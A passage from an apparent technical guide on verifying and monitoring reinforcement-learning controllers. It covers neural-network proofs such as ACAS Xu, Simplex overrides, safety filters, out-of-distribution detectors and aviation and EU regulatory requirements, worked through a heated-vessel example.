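With *w* at most 0.05, a level in the top row ends no higher than 1 − 0.05 + 0.05 = 1. A level in the middle row ends at most 0.55 from the target, and the bottom row mirrors the top. The tree therefore keeps the level in the safe set. Treating state and action as independent gives the exact answer here because the action is constant within each row, whereas it gave a false alarm for the original policy.

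The proof applies to the tree, not the network. The tree's action differs from the network's by up to 2.5 centimetres per step, so the engineers can use the result only if they install the tree, or if they also prove a limit on that difference and include it in *w*. The tree may also perform worse, because it does not respond to deviations of less than half a metre, so the level will vary more than under the original policy.

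Larger problems need larger trees, but a tree with a million branches may be no easier to verify than a network, and a small tree may copy the network inaccurately. Researchers have also tried extracting other simple models. For example, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites a 2022 method by Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez for distilling RL policies with formal guarantees.

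### What did the ACAS Xu proofs show?

The best-known proofs about a neural-network controller concern the 45 small networks that compress the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues tested a verification program called Reluplex on these networks. A typical property was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in the stated range. Reluplex proved some properties and found inputs that broke others.

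Each neuron in these networks passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so it is either on or off. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states. Verification programs can rule out most of these without examining them, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with network size. Marzari and colleagues report that many current tools perform about equally well on one of the standard ACAS Xu properties, but that their performance differs much more on RL policies.

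The ACAS Xu proofs cover one decision at a time, so they don't show that two aircraft will stay apart. For the vessel, engineers might prove that the network orders the inlet to close whenever the measured level reaches 3.8 metres. That proof would still hold with the worn valve from the previous section, which takes 15 seconds to close. But sensor errors and the controller's response can add 6 seconds, and in the worst surge the level rises from 3.8 to 4 metres in 20 seconds, so it could reach 4 metres before the valve has closed. Marzari and colleagues also warn that a policy can pass a check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors add up.

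To prove something about an encounter, a tool has to combine the networks with a model of how the aircraft move. The 2026 competition included such a task, based on VerticalCAS, a simplified relative of ACAS X. The pilot's aircraft starts at one of four climb rates, and the two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for the first ten seconds. If the pilot always responds with the middle of the allowed accelerations, this requirement holds for two of the four climb rates. If the pilot always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, it holds for only one. Sasaki and colleagues report actual violations in the other cases.

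Even these violations are not near mid-air collisions. The aircraft start 25 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so at least 15 seconds remain when the ten-second check ends. A system could come close to the other aircraft's altitude early on and still avoid that aircraft, or pass the check and have a conflict later.

When a property fails, engineers also want to know where. *Enumeration* methods map the whole region of inputs that lead to an unsafe action, and developers can use this map to choose situations for further training. On a VerticalCAS network, an exact method in Marzari and colleagues' comparison took an hour and three quarters, while an approximate one took 0.3 seconds and covered 90.5% of the unsafe region. The approximate map may be enough for retraining, but it would be dangerous to treat everything outside it as safe.

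### Can efficiency be proved?

Deadlines are the easiest kind of efficiency requirement to prove. The tools can check that every run reaches a goal in time as well as that it avoids danger. In the competition, three tools proved that the simple car reaches its goal region within 10 seconds from anywhere in a small set of starts. Certificates can also give deadlines. If surges in the vessel add at most 0.01 metres per step, the deviation after *t* steps is at most

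$$0.2+0.8\times 0.95^{\,t}$$

from any safe start. The level must therefore return to within 30 centimetres of the target in 41 steps, or about three and a half minutes.

To verify energy use, the model needs an extra state variable that records how much energy is left. Reachability analysis can then show that a battery never runs out, but it provides little information about average use because it assumes the worst disturbance at every step. Model checking can calculate an average, as Imrie and colleagues did for time in unsafe zones. If the model includes the probabilities for every action, not just those the policy takes, the model checker can also calculate the best result that any policy could achieve. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* uses this result as a reference for judging policies. A policy that succeeds on 60% of runs would look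 much better if the best possible figure were 62% than if it were 95%.

The time a controller needs to choose an action is usually easier to limit than its behaviour. An ordinary feedforward network does the same calculations whatever its input. Each VerticalCAS network has three inputs, five layers of 20 neurons and nine outputs, so it needs 1,840 multiplications for every decision. On a simple processor, engineers can use that count to work out the *worst-case execution time*, the longest the calculation could take. Processors that share memory between programs are harder to analyse, because another program can delay the network. A controller that searches through future moves, as KataGo does, also needs a fixed limit on the search.

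### What if the model is wrong?

Nobody can prove that a set of equations matches a real machine, and small modelling choices can reverse a verdict. The competition's single-pendulum task is to determine whether a network brings a pendulum into a safe range and keeps it there. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach modelled the motor command as constant for 0.05 seconds between updates and proved that the network meets this requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, modelled the network as responding continuously and found a run that violates it. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) noted the same disagreement a year earlier. Akinwande and colleagues also list the requirement as false in their discrete-time version. All three verdicts can be correct because each applies to a different model.

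The hand proof for the vessel is just as sensitive. Suppose the controller acts on a reading that is five seconds old, and takes over from a human operator when the level has just risen from 3.95 to 4 metres. The controller removes 5% of the old deviation, or 0.0475 metres, while a surge adds 0.05 metres, so the level goes 2.5 millimetres over the limit. The vessel's half-metre margin makes this harmless, but the claim that the level never leaves the band is no longer true.

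Defenders of proof reasonably reply that the model's errors can be treated as part of the disturbance. If surges add at most 0.04 metres per step and the model's prediction is never wrong by more than 0.01 metres, the original proof still works. The engineers then have to justify a limit on a physical quantity, which is more manageable than understanding every decision of a neural network. They can compare the limit with recordings from the plant, and a monitor can check it while the controller runs.

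Recordings alone can't establish the 0.01 limit on the model's error. Thirty batches contain 86,400 five-second steps. If the error stays below that limit in all of them, and the steps are independent, the engineers can rule out violations more frequent than about one step in 29,000. A batch has 2,880 steps, so about one batch in ten could still contain a violation. Thirty batches without an overflow would rule out about the same failure rate. The proof needs stronger support for its limits, such as a physical maximum on the pump's flow.

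Simulated tests also depend on a model, so this problem is not a reason to prefer them to proofs. Even if the model is imperfect, a failed proof can be useful, provided it produces a specific run that breaks the requirement. On the competition's aircraft task, three tools found such runs, and JuliaReach's breaks the requirement within seven control steps. Engineers with a real aircraft could test that run's starting state in a more accurate simulator to see whether the failure also happens there.

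The reply works only for errors that the engineers thought to include. It doesn't cover the foam that makes the vessel's gauge read too low, because the proof assumes that the controller receives the true level.

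## What protection is needed while the controller is running?

If foam makes the heated vessel's gauge read too low, a proof that assumes a correct reading no longer applies. Engineers therefore need protection during operation as well as evidence gathered beforehand. The main form is *runtime assurance*, in which a separately verified monitor overrides the policy when it is about to break a safety limit. Other monitors check for unfamiliar conditions or gradual wear. An override can enforce a limit even on a bad policy if it acts while recovery is still possible, but it can't make the policy perform well. Some systems also have no safe state to fall back on.

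### How an override works

The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the vessel, it could work like this:

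1. The policy proposes a valve command.
2. The monitor checks whether the backup could still keep the level in range after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes to the valves. If not, the backup takes over and closes the inlet.
4. The backup stays in charge until the level has dropped far enough for the policy to resume.

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems, describes the same arrangement for functions too complex to verify fully. It adds an input manager that supplies data to the monitor.

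The backup should work differently from the policy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that running several copies of a learned component gives little protection against design faults, because the copies can all fail together. The vessel's backup could be a fixed rule connected to its own float switch, which would be less affected by foam than the gauge is.

### Why the monitor must act early

The delays behind the vessel's requirement V2 also affect the monitor. In the worst surge, when the level rises 1 centimetre a second, the sensor errors, a one-second response and the valve's closing time can together leave the true level 18 centimetres above the reading that triggered the switch. To keep the level below 4 metres, the monitor has to switch by the time the reading reaches 3.82 metres. With a worn valve that takes 15 seconds to close, this limit drops to 3.79 metres, so a monitor set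 to 3.8 metres would act too late.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, distinguish between the states that satisfy the safety limits, *S*_ok, and a smaller set, *S*_h, from which the system can stay within them. One of their definitions of the smaller set uses the backup:

$$S_h=\{\,s:\ \phi_k(s)\in S_{\text{ok}}\ \text{ for every future step } k\,\}$$

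Here *φ*ₖ(*s*) is the state that the backup would reach *k* steps after taking over in state *s*. Their more general definition, as printed, is too weak because it requires only that some action keep the *next* state within the limits. If the level is 3.95 metres in a full surge with the inlet open, it will still be within the limits a second later, but it is already too late for closing the valve to keep it there.

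Engineers can calculate *S*_h in advance, as with the 3.82-metre threshold, or have the monitor simulate the backup before each command. For a policy that balances a pendulum, Hamilton and colleagues' monitor simulates the proposed action, then up to 100 steps under the backup. If the simulated pendulum leaves its limits, the backup takes over.

A fixed threshold has to allow for the worst conditions. If the vessel's level is rising at only 0.4 centimetres a second, the same calculation gives a threshold of 3.91 metres, provided that the flow can't surge while the valve closes. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) adapt a mobile robot's safety limits to current conditions in a similar way. They calculate safe regions for different conditions in advance, and the monitor assembles the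 relevant one while the robot drives. This took the monitor 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between commands.

### Shields built from temporal logic

Some rules depend on what has already happened. For example, after closing the inlet, the vessel's controller must not reopen it until the level is below 3.7 metres. A *shield* can enforce such rules. Hasanbeig and colleagues outline the usual construction, which turns the rule's temporal-logic formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks the relevant history. Engineers combine the automaton with a model of the system and treat the result as a game in which the controller chooses the commands and an opponent chooses the disturbances. A program deletes every state from which the opponent can force a violation, and the shield blocks any command that could lead to a deleted state.

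Suppose the vessel's model uses 10-centimetre levels and 10-second steps. The level can rise 10 centimetres per step until the inlet valve is shut, and closing the valve takes two steps. The program deletes the state "4.0 metres, valve half closed" because one more step of inflow can push the level over the limit. It must then also delete "3.9 metres, valve open", because a command to close the valve there can lead to the first deleted state. At 3.8 metres with the valve open, the shield allows only the command to close it.

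The disadvantage is that engineers have to build a model that covers every state that matters. As with model checking, the number of states grows very quickly as they add variables.

### Filters that make the smallest correction

A Simplex monitor replaces the policy's command entirely. A *control-barrier filter* changes it only as much as necessary, using a barrier function of the kind that engineers use in proofs. In the simple vessel model from the previous section, *e* is the level's distance above 3 metres, *a* is the change the controller makes in the next five seconds, and a surge can add up to 0.05 metres. The filter for the upper limit solves

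$$\min_a\ (a-a_{\text{policy}})^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad a\le 0.25\,(1-e)-0.05$$

The constraint lets the level rise by at most a quarter of its remaining distance to the limit in each step, even in the worst surge. Suppose the policy commands a rise of 4 centimetres. At 3.6 metres, the filter allows a commanded rise of up to 5 centimetres, so the command goes through unchanged. At 3.9 metres, the filter changes the command to a drop of 2.5 centimetres.

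Jäger and colleagues list several problems with such filters. Near the limit, small fluctuations can switch the constraint on and off rapidly, which wears out valves and motors. For some systems, the calculation is hard to finish within a guaranteed time. The calculation may also have no solution. For example, if the vessel's pump can remove only 3 centimetres per step, it can't make the 5-centimetre drop that the filter requires at 4 metres.

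Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as danger approaches. This is smoother but harder to verify, because the commands can cancel out. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the backup steers right, the blended command may lead straight into it.

### What overrides do to safety and performance

In Chen and Liu's field of 50 moving obstacles, a filter of this kind cut collisions from 31.7% of runs to 0.8% and raised successful crossings from 2% to 50.2%. In the remaining 49% of runs, the vehicle neither crashed nor arrived, so the filter made it much safer but not reliable. When the policy also learned from the filter's corrections, successful crossings rose to 89.8% and the collision rate stayed the same. These results depend on the filter having accurate positions and velocities for the obstacles.

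Hamilton and colleagues studied how a policy trained with an override behaves without it. They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each combination of settings. The results here are for PPO with a Simplex override that simulates the backup. The penalty is a small deduction from the reward each time the override acts.

| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with override | Success without it |
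|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Spacecraft docking, 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Spacecraft docking, 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In the second row, the average return also fell from 2.02 to −22.39. This is probably because the override replaced the policy's dangerous commands in training, so the policy never experienced their consequences. The penalty makes the policy less likely to depend on the override but doesn't prevent it, and whether the dependence develops varies with the random seed. Across all the experiments, the policies that did best without an override were generally those trained without one and penalised for breaking the limits, but training this way is acceptable only in a simulator.

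A policy's dependence on the override may be acceptable if the override will always be present. But it makes any failure of the override more dangerous, so engineers should test the policy both with and without the override.

The frequency of overrides also indicates how much of the control comes from the policy. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy normally chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. When the researchers fixed the waiting time on a pendulum task, the override fired on 80.6% of steps, and the system in effect fell back on a conventional controller. The system's safety record would then be weak evidence about the policy. When the policy made both choices, the override improved efficiency. Policies with it needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per run than policies without it.

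### The cost of switching back and forth

Suppose the policy would fill the vessel to 3.9 metres, but the backup closes the inlet at 3.8. The level falls, the policy resumes control, and the level rises again. If each cycle takes a minute, the inlet closes 240 times in a four-hour batch. The level stays within its range, but the valve wears out and the batch may finish late.

Engineers can reduce the switching by setting the threshold for returning control well below the threshold for taking it away. They can also set a *dwell time*, a minimum period between switches. This also helps stability, because switching between two stable controllers can make a system unstable if the effects of one switch haven't died down before the next. The dwell time must never delay a switch to the backup when the level is about to leave its range, so it should apply to the return of control.

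A safety filter can also switch back and forth between hazards. Chen and Liu show a vehicle oscillating between two obstacles because the filter pushed it away from whichever was dangerous at that moment. When they changed the filter to account for all approaching obstacles, successful crossings rose from 50.2% to 68.6%. Collisions rose from 0.8% to 1.4%, which could easily be chance.

A requirement should therefore limit how often the override may act. If each override stops the vessel's inflow for three minutes and a batch has ten minutes to spare, four overrides make the batch late. A rising number of overrides is also an early sign that the policy or the plant has changed.

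### Can a monitor recognise unfamiliar conditions?

Under the vessel's requirement V5, the existing controller takes over when liquid thickness or supply pressure goes outside the nine operating cells. Engineers can measure both, but a condition that nobody listed is harder to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, notes that RL has no labels or ground truth against which to define an unfamiliar input.

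Many detectors learn to predict the next state from the current state and action, then raise an alarm when the prediction is badly wrong. Others check the inputs directly. In *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct a warehouse vehicle's camera images. The network reconstructed unfamiliar obstacles poorly, and this error could trigger a backup as simple as stopping and waiting for help.

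The most informative test of whether such alarms prevent accidents comes from Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?* Their simulated robot arm picked up a box and moved it to a target, succeeding in 99 of 100 normal runs. They then changed the task in five ways, with 100 runs of each, and counted the runs in which the box fell to the floor or dropped more than 10 centimetres onto the table. By replaying these runs, they found the last moment at which stopping the arm would have prevented the fall. The last column here gives the results for PEDM, the best of their three detectors on average, worked out from the published rates:

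| Change | Runs with a dangerous fall | Stopping could have prevented it | PEDM raised an alarm in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 51 |
| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 13 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 29 |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 20 |
| Total | 198 | 151 | 122 |

PEDM could therefore have prevented about six in ten of the falls. However, it also raised alarms in an average of 81% of the runs that ended without a fall. Those alarms correctly indicated that the task had changed, but stopping the arm was unnecessary. For example, the policy still succeeded in 89 runs with the box near the table's edge.

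The usual score for detectors, AUROC, hid this problem. It measures how well a detector separates steps in changed conditions from normal steps, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. All three detectors averaged about 0.9, but AUROC does not measure whether the change is dangerous or whether the alarm comes in time.

Later research has improved detection but has not settled whether better detection prevents accidents. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) reports up to 17% better detection than earlier methods. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, found that several detectors recognised disturbed sensor readings accurately, but that delayed readings and changes in how the system responds to actions remained difficult to detect. They also found that common tests are flawed because some detectors' scores drift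 upwards during every run, which makes a fault introduced halfway through seem easy to detect. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 when they compared each score with one from the same moment of a normal run.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a follow-up by the same team with fifteen detectors and six simulated tasks, corrected for this drift. The detector with the fewest false alarms still flagged 12.8% of normal steps when set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. At that rate, if the vessel's monitor checked every five seconds, it would flag about 370 steps in a normal four-hour batch. Many would belong to the same alarm, because the detector averages its score over 20 steps, but operators would probably still switch it off. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more faults.

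These detectors are therefore better suited to slowing a machine or calling an operator than to shutting it off. When engineers know which quantity matters, they should measure it directly. For instance, they can detect a delay from a time stamp on each gauge reading, without a learned detector.

### Watching for drift

Wear usually shows up as a small, lasting change, which can stay below an alarm threshold for months. A *cumulative sum* detector, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become significant:

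$$g_t=\max(0,\ g_{t-1}+x_t-\nu-k)$$

Here *x*ₜ is the latest measurement, *ν* is its normal value, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose the vessel's inlet normally closes in 12 seconds, the allowance is 0.5, and the alarm sounds when *g* reaches 5. If wear increases the closing time to 13 seconds, each batch adds 0.5 to *g*, so the alarm sounds after ten batches, or about four days at 1,000 batches a year. The closing time is then still one second below the 14 seconds that a monitor set to 3.8 metres can tolerate.

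This method suits lasting changes but can miss a brief fault. Engineers also need to track how often each operating cell occurs, because a plant can gradually shift towards difficult products even when every valve and sensor works correctly.

### Frozen, retrained or still learning?

A frozen policy keeps its evidence for as long as the conditions behind that evidence hold. Retraining can adapt it to a worn valve or a new product, but the developers then have a different policy, and much of the old evidence no longer applies:

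| What changes | Evidence to renew | Evidence that can stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen policy in service) | Regular checks of valve times, sensor delays and operating cells | Everything else, while the checks pass |
| Policy retrained | Tests in every cell, proofs about the network, override frequency, detector thresholds | Proofs about the monitor and backup |
| New type of valve or sensor | Switching threshold, proof that the backup recovers, simulator checks, tests of the whole system | Proofs about single decisions of the network |
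| Monitor or backup changed | Switching threshold, proof of recovery, tests of the whole system | Proofs about single decisions of the network |

The detector thresholds need checking after retraining because the new policy visits different states, and a detector fitted to the old policy's runs may flag those states as unfamiliar. Regulators also have rules about which changes need approval.

Demonstrating that the vessel meets its limit of one bad batch in 10,000 takes 29,956 clean batches per cell with the same policy. If a policy learns in service and updates itself after every batch, no version of it runs for more than one. The only evidence that still applies after an update is evidence that would hold for any policy, such as a proof about the monitor and backup. This is a good reason to use a Simplex design, which engineers have also used to update controllers while a system is running.

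Hasanbeig and colleagues offer some protection during learning. Their agent starts with limited knowledge of how its actions affect the system and avoids those it predicts will be unsafe. The range of permitted actions grows as it learns more. The researchers compare this to a trainee helicopter pilot who lifts off slightly, lands, and gradually hovers for longer. This can reduce accidents while the agent explores, but an update could still make the policy slower or less consistent.

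Most plants could avoid this problem by training a copy of the policy on recorded batches while the frozen version continues to run the process. The developers can test the copy before they install it, so the controller is retrained periodically instead of learning in service.

### Does a verified backup make other assurance unnecessary?

Haider and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for a monitor that gives control either to the learned component or to a safe fallback. Its proponents claimed that only the recovery system would then need certification. The idea is attractive because a fixed rule that closes a valve is much easier to verify than a neural network.

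The claim is partly right. If the monitor, backup and sensors all work, the vessel's level stays in range whatever the policy commands, and engineers can establish this without understanding the network.

But the policy still determines how often the plant needs the safety switch, which is why the vessel's requirement V1 allows only one bad batch in 10,000. By the same calculation, a policy that needs the switch in one batch in ten leads to one injury every ten years. The engineers have to limit the policy's failure rate unless they can make the switch about a thousand times more reliable.

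An override also enforces only the limits written into it. In Hamilton and colleagues' docking task, the override limits the spacecraft's speed to 0.2 metres per second, plus about 0.002 for every metre of distance. At 20 metres, where the docking region begins, the limit is 0.24 metres per second. But any speed above 0.2 in that region counts as a crash, so a spacecraft could obey the override's limit and still be counted as crashing.

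A backup also cannot provide consistent or efficient performance, since closing the inlet makes no product. The requirements for finishing on time and saving energy need their own evidence in every cell, obtained with the policy and the override working together.

The monitor also depends on other assurance work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes runtime protection as a layer that uses thresholds from testing and properties from verification. Without tests of the valve, for instance, nobody would know whether to set the vessel's monitor to 3.82 metres or 3.79.

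Some systems have no safe backup in certain states. Stopping the robot arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 falls with the moving box. In one of Chen and Liu's collisions, four obstacles closed in on the vehicle from three directions, and no action met all the safety constraints. An aircraft without enough fuel for another landing attempt can't safely abandon the one it is making, and a drug pump may harm the patient whether it stops or continues. In a flight test, a safety pilot can sometimes take over but can't recover the aircraft from every state. Engineers have to keep such systems away from states where recovery is impossible, for example by requiring more fuel before an approach begins. Where they can't, safety depends on the policy, which they need to test or verify to the full standard.

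## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Most safety rules for machines require developers to show that a system is safe in its intended conditions, however they produced its controller. These rules don't mention reinforcement learning (RL). Aviation regulators and standards groups have begun to write guidance for RL, but none of it is binding yet. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require some controllers to "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. Very few rules require efficiency, except where a slow response or a shortage of memory would be dangerous.

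### What has EASA proposed?

In June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, with ten weeks for comments. It adds guidance on RL, on symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicit facts and rules) and on the most automated class of systems. EASA (2026) still described it as a proposal in a September briefing for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The previous version, Issue 02, dates from March 2024. Neither version is law, but EASA uses the concept papers to tell applicants what evidence it expects and to prepare later rules.

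EASA sorts AI systems into four levels, according to how much they leave to people. The examples here are only illustrations:

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People; the AI only gathers and analyses information in the background | Software that sorts engine readings |
| 1 | A person, with the AI's help | A suggested climb that the pilot can accept or reject |
| 2 | The AI acts, but a person oversees it | An automatic course change that the pilot can cancel |
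| 3 | The AI, with little or no human intervention during operation | A delivery drone that flies and lands itself |

An RL policy that issues its own commands is at Level 2 or 3. Level 3 raises the problem of who would notice a mistake. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the concept paper's opening chapters, describes two answers. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, so the alert must come early enough for the person to respond. Under delegated oversight, a separate system monitors the policy. This closely resembles runtime assurance and has the same limits.

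### How EASA's objectives apply to a learned controller

EASA's guidance centres on *learning assurance*. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result works in situations it did not train on. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare this approach with the American one. The objectives they describe come from the earlier concept papers, which concentrate on supervised learning. The last column here is an interpretation of what each objective would mean for a frozen RL policy:

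| Objective | What EASA asks for | Equivalent for an RL policy |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Data that is complete, accurate and correctly labelled | A simulator that matches the real system and covers its operating domain |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Suitable performance measures, checked on independent data | Test runs that the developers haven't seen, with results for each operating cell |
| LM-03 | An identified training environment, qualified if the applicant relies on it as evidence | The same, with the simulator and reward function included |
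| LM-04 | A numerical limit on how much worse the model may do on new inputs | A limit on the failure rate over complete new runs |
| LM-06 | Evidence that moving the model to aircraft hardware does not degrade it | The same, tested in a closed loop, where small differences can build up |

The data objectives are the hardest to apply to RL, because RL has no labels. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, Issue 03 widens them to cover training scenarios as well as data. This resembles the change from AMLAS to AMLAS-RL.

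LM-04 is easier to apply. If a frozen policy fails in a fraction *p̂* of *n* independent new runs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on its true failure rate *p*, with confidence 1 − *δ*:

$$p\le \hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The delivery vehicle collided on 5.4% of 500 random missions. At 95% confidence, the formula adds 5.5 percentage points, which puts the upper limit at 10.9%, just above the 10% the vehicle is allowed. The Wilson interval for the same missions ended at 7.7%, which would meet the requirement. A regulator who asks for a numerical bound therefore also needs to say which methods are acceptable.

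EASA asks for more than good average performance. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, its objectives require stable and robust behaviour across the entire operating domain, including edge cases, where one condition is at an extreme, and corner cases, where several are. The heated vessel's ninth cell is a corner case because it combines thick liquid with surging pressure. These objectives come close to requiring consistency in every cell, but applicants still have to define the cells and choose the thresholds.

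Regulators ask for more evidence when a failure could do more harm. Aviation engineers grade each function from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only in components below grades A and B, and only if developers used supervised learning and finished training before deployment. A policy trained by reinforcement learning to fly an airliner would fail both conditions.

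According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes that Issue 03 lower the required grade by one level for systems that demonstrably make flying safer overall, except where a failure would be most catastrophic. This makes sense for systems such as collision avoidance, where rejecting a good system can also lead to deaths. But an overall benefit is an average, so EASA should check it in each operating cell before accepting less evidence.

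### The rules now in preparation leave RL out

EASA is drafting its binding rules separately from the concept papers. In November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a first set of general specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to extend it to RL later. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, which predates the agency's guidance on RL.

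The public comment period on the NPA closed in March 2026, and AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular parts of aviation. Developers of RL controllers therefore face at least one more round of rulemaking after the rules for other machine learning are ready.

The matching industry standard has the same gap. In October 2026, a joint committee of the European aviation standards body EUROCAE and the American organisation SAE was still drafting ED-324/ARP6983, on developing aircraft systems with machine learning. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and 30 June 2027 for a separate report on RL. That report is a gap analysis, so it should identify what the standard lacks for RL, and any new requirements would have to come later.

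The likely uses of AI may explain this order. Waller's examples in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* are mostly computer vision tasks, such as spotting other aircraft or debris on a runway. Only a few, such as resolving conflicts between flights, involve choosing actions.

The committee's page also describes AI in aircraft as fundamentally non-deterministic, which is misleading for a frozen policy. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a trained model's outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. A frozen network gives the same command for the same input if its designers have switched off any random choice of actions, although its runs still vary with the conditions.

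### What does the FAA ask for?

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual projects instead of general guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how an applicant proposes a use of AI, then records the agreed evidence with the FAA in an *issue paper*. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to work within existing safety processes where these are adequate, and to start with uses where a failure would do little harm.

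The FAA's roadmap distinguishes between "learned" AI, which doesn't change after deployment, and "learning" AI, which adapts in service. The FAA's first approvals will cover only learned AI. A frozen RL policy counts as learned even though it was trained by trial and error, so the FAA doesn't exclude it in principle. However, the FAA hasn't set out what evidence would be enough for approval.

Its best-known trial is a function from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is graded D, the second-lowest grade, because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this evidence could meet its rules. (One of the three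 authors who report this, Darren Cofer, works for Collins.)

The trial is a limited precedent for RL because engineers can run the original algorithm to find the right answer for any test input, just as Julian and colleagues could compare their networks with the ACAS Xu table. An RL policy usually has no such reference, so its developers would need to agree with the FAA on closed-loop tests and on how accurate the simulator must be.

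### What does the EU AI Act require?

The AI Act is a general law, and most of its duties concern *high-risk* systems. It defines AI to include software that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list RL among the methods this definition covers.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act contains the main performance requirements. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The article permits the use of backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this, which fits runtime assurance well.

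This wording clearly covers consistency over time. It covers consistency across operating conditions less directly, through robustness, and doesn't require results for each operating cell or set any figures. Article 9 fills part of the gap by requiring tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A developer could therefore use a limit such as one bad batch in 10,000, if they set it before the test and can explain why it suits the purpose.

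Article 15 also covers feedback loops, but in a narrower sense than a control engineer might expect. It requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to reduce, as far as possible, the effect of "possibly biased outputs" on later inputs. For example, if a water company's controller learns from its own records and rarely opens one valve, it collects little information about that valve and may keep undervaluing it. A frozen policy also affects its own next input, but this duty doesn't apply to it because it has stopped learning. The policy must still meet the general duty to be robust.

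A controller can be high-risk in two ways:

- It is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU product laws, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. Lifts, pressure equipment and many medical devices are examples. After the 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, these duties start on 2 August 2028.
- It is a safety component in running critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties start on 2 December 2027.

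A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An RL controller that keeps gas pressure within safe limits in a supply network would probably qualify, while one that adjusts office lighting to save energy would not. The heated vessel's controller is a less clear case because chemical production is not on the infrastructure list. It would be high-risk only through a product law, such as the one on pressure equipment.

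For aircraft, cars and trains, the Act's requirements apply through each sector's own rules. Article 108 provides for this in aviation, and EASA says NPA 2025-07 is its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15. Aviation's version of the consistency requirement is therefore still in draft, and the draft doesn't yet cover RL.

### Factories and road vehicles

*Functional safety* standards deal with the risk that a control or protection system fails to do its job. Under the process industry's standard, IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, unless they build it to the same standard as a safety system. The standard makes no exception for learned controllers.

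The heated vessel's limit of one bad four-hour batch in 10,000 equals one failure in 40,000 hours, which the engineers can claim if they have the evidence. If they wanted the risk of injury to be ten times lower, the policy would need to fail only once in 400,000 hours. They could not claim that figure for an ordinary controller, even after millions of simulated batches without a failure, so they would have to improve the separate safety switch instead.

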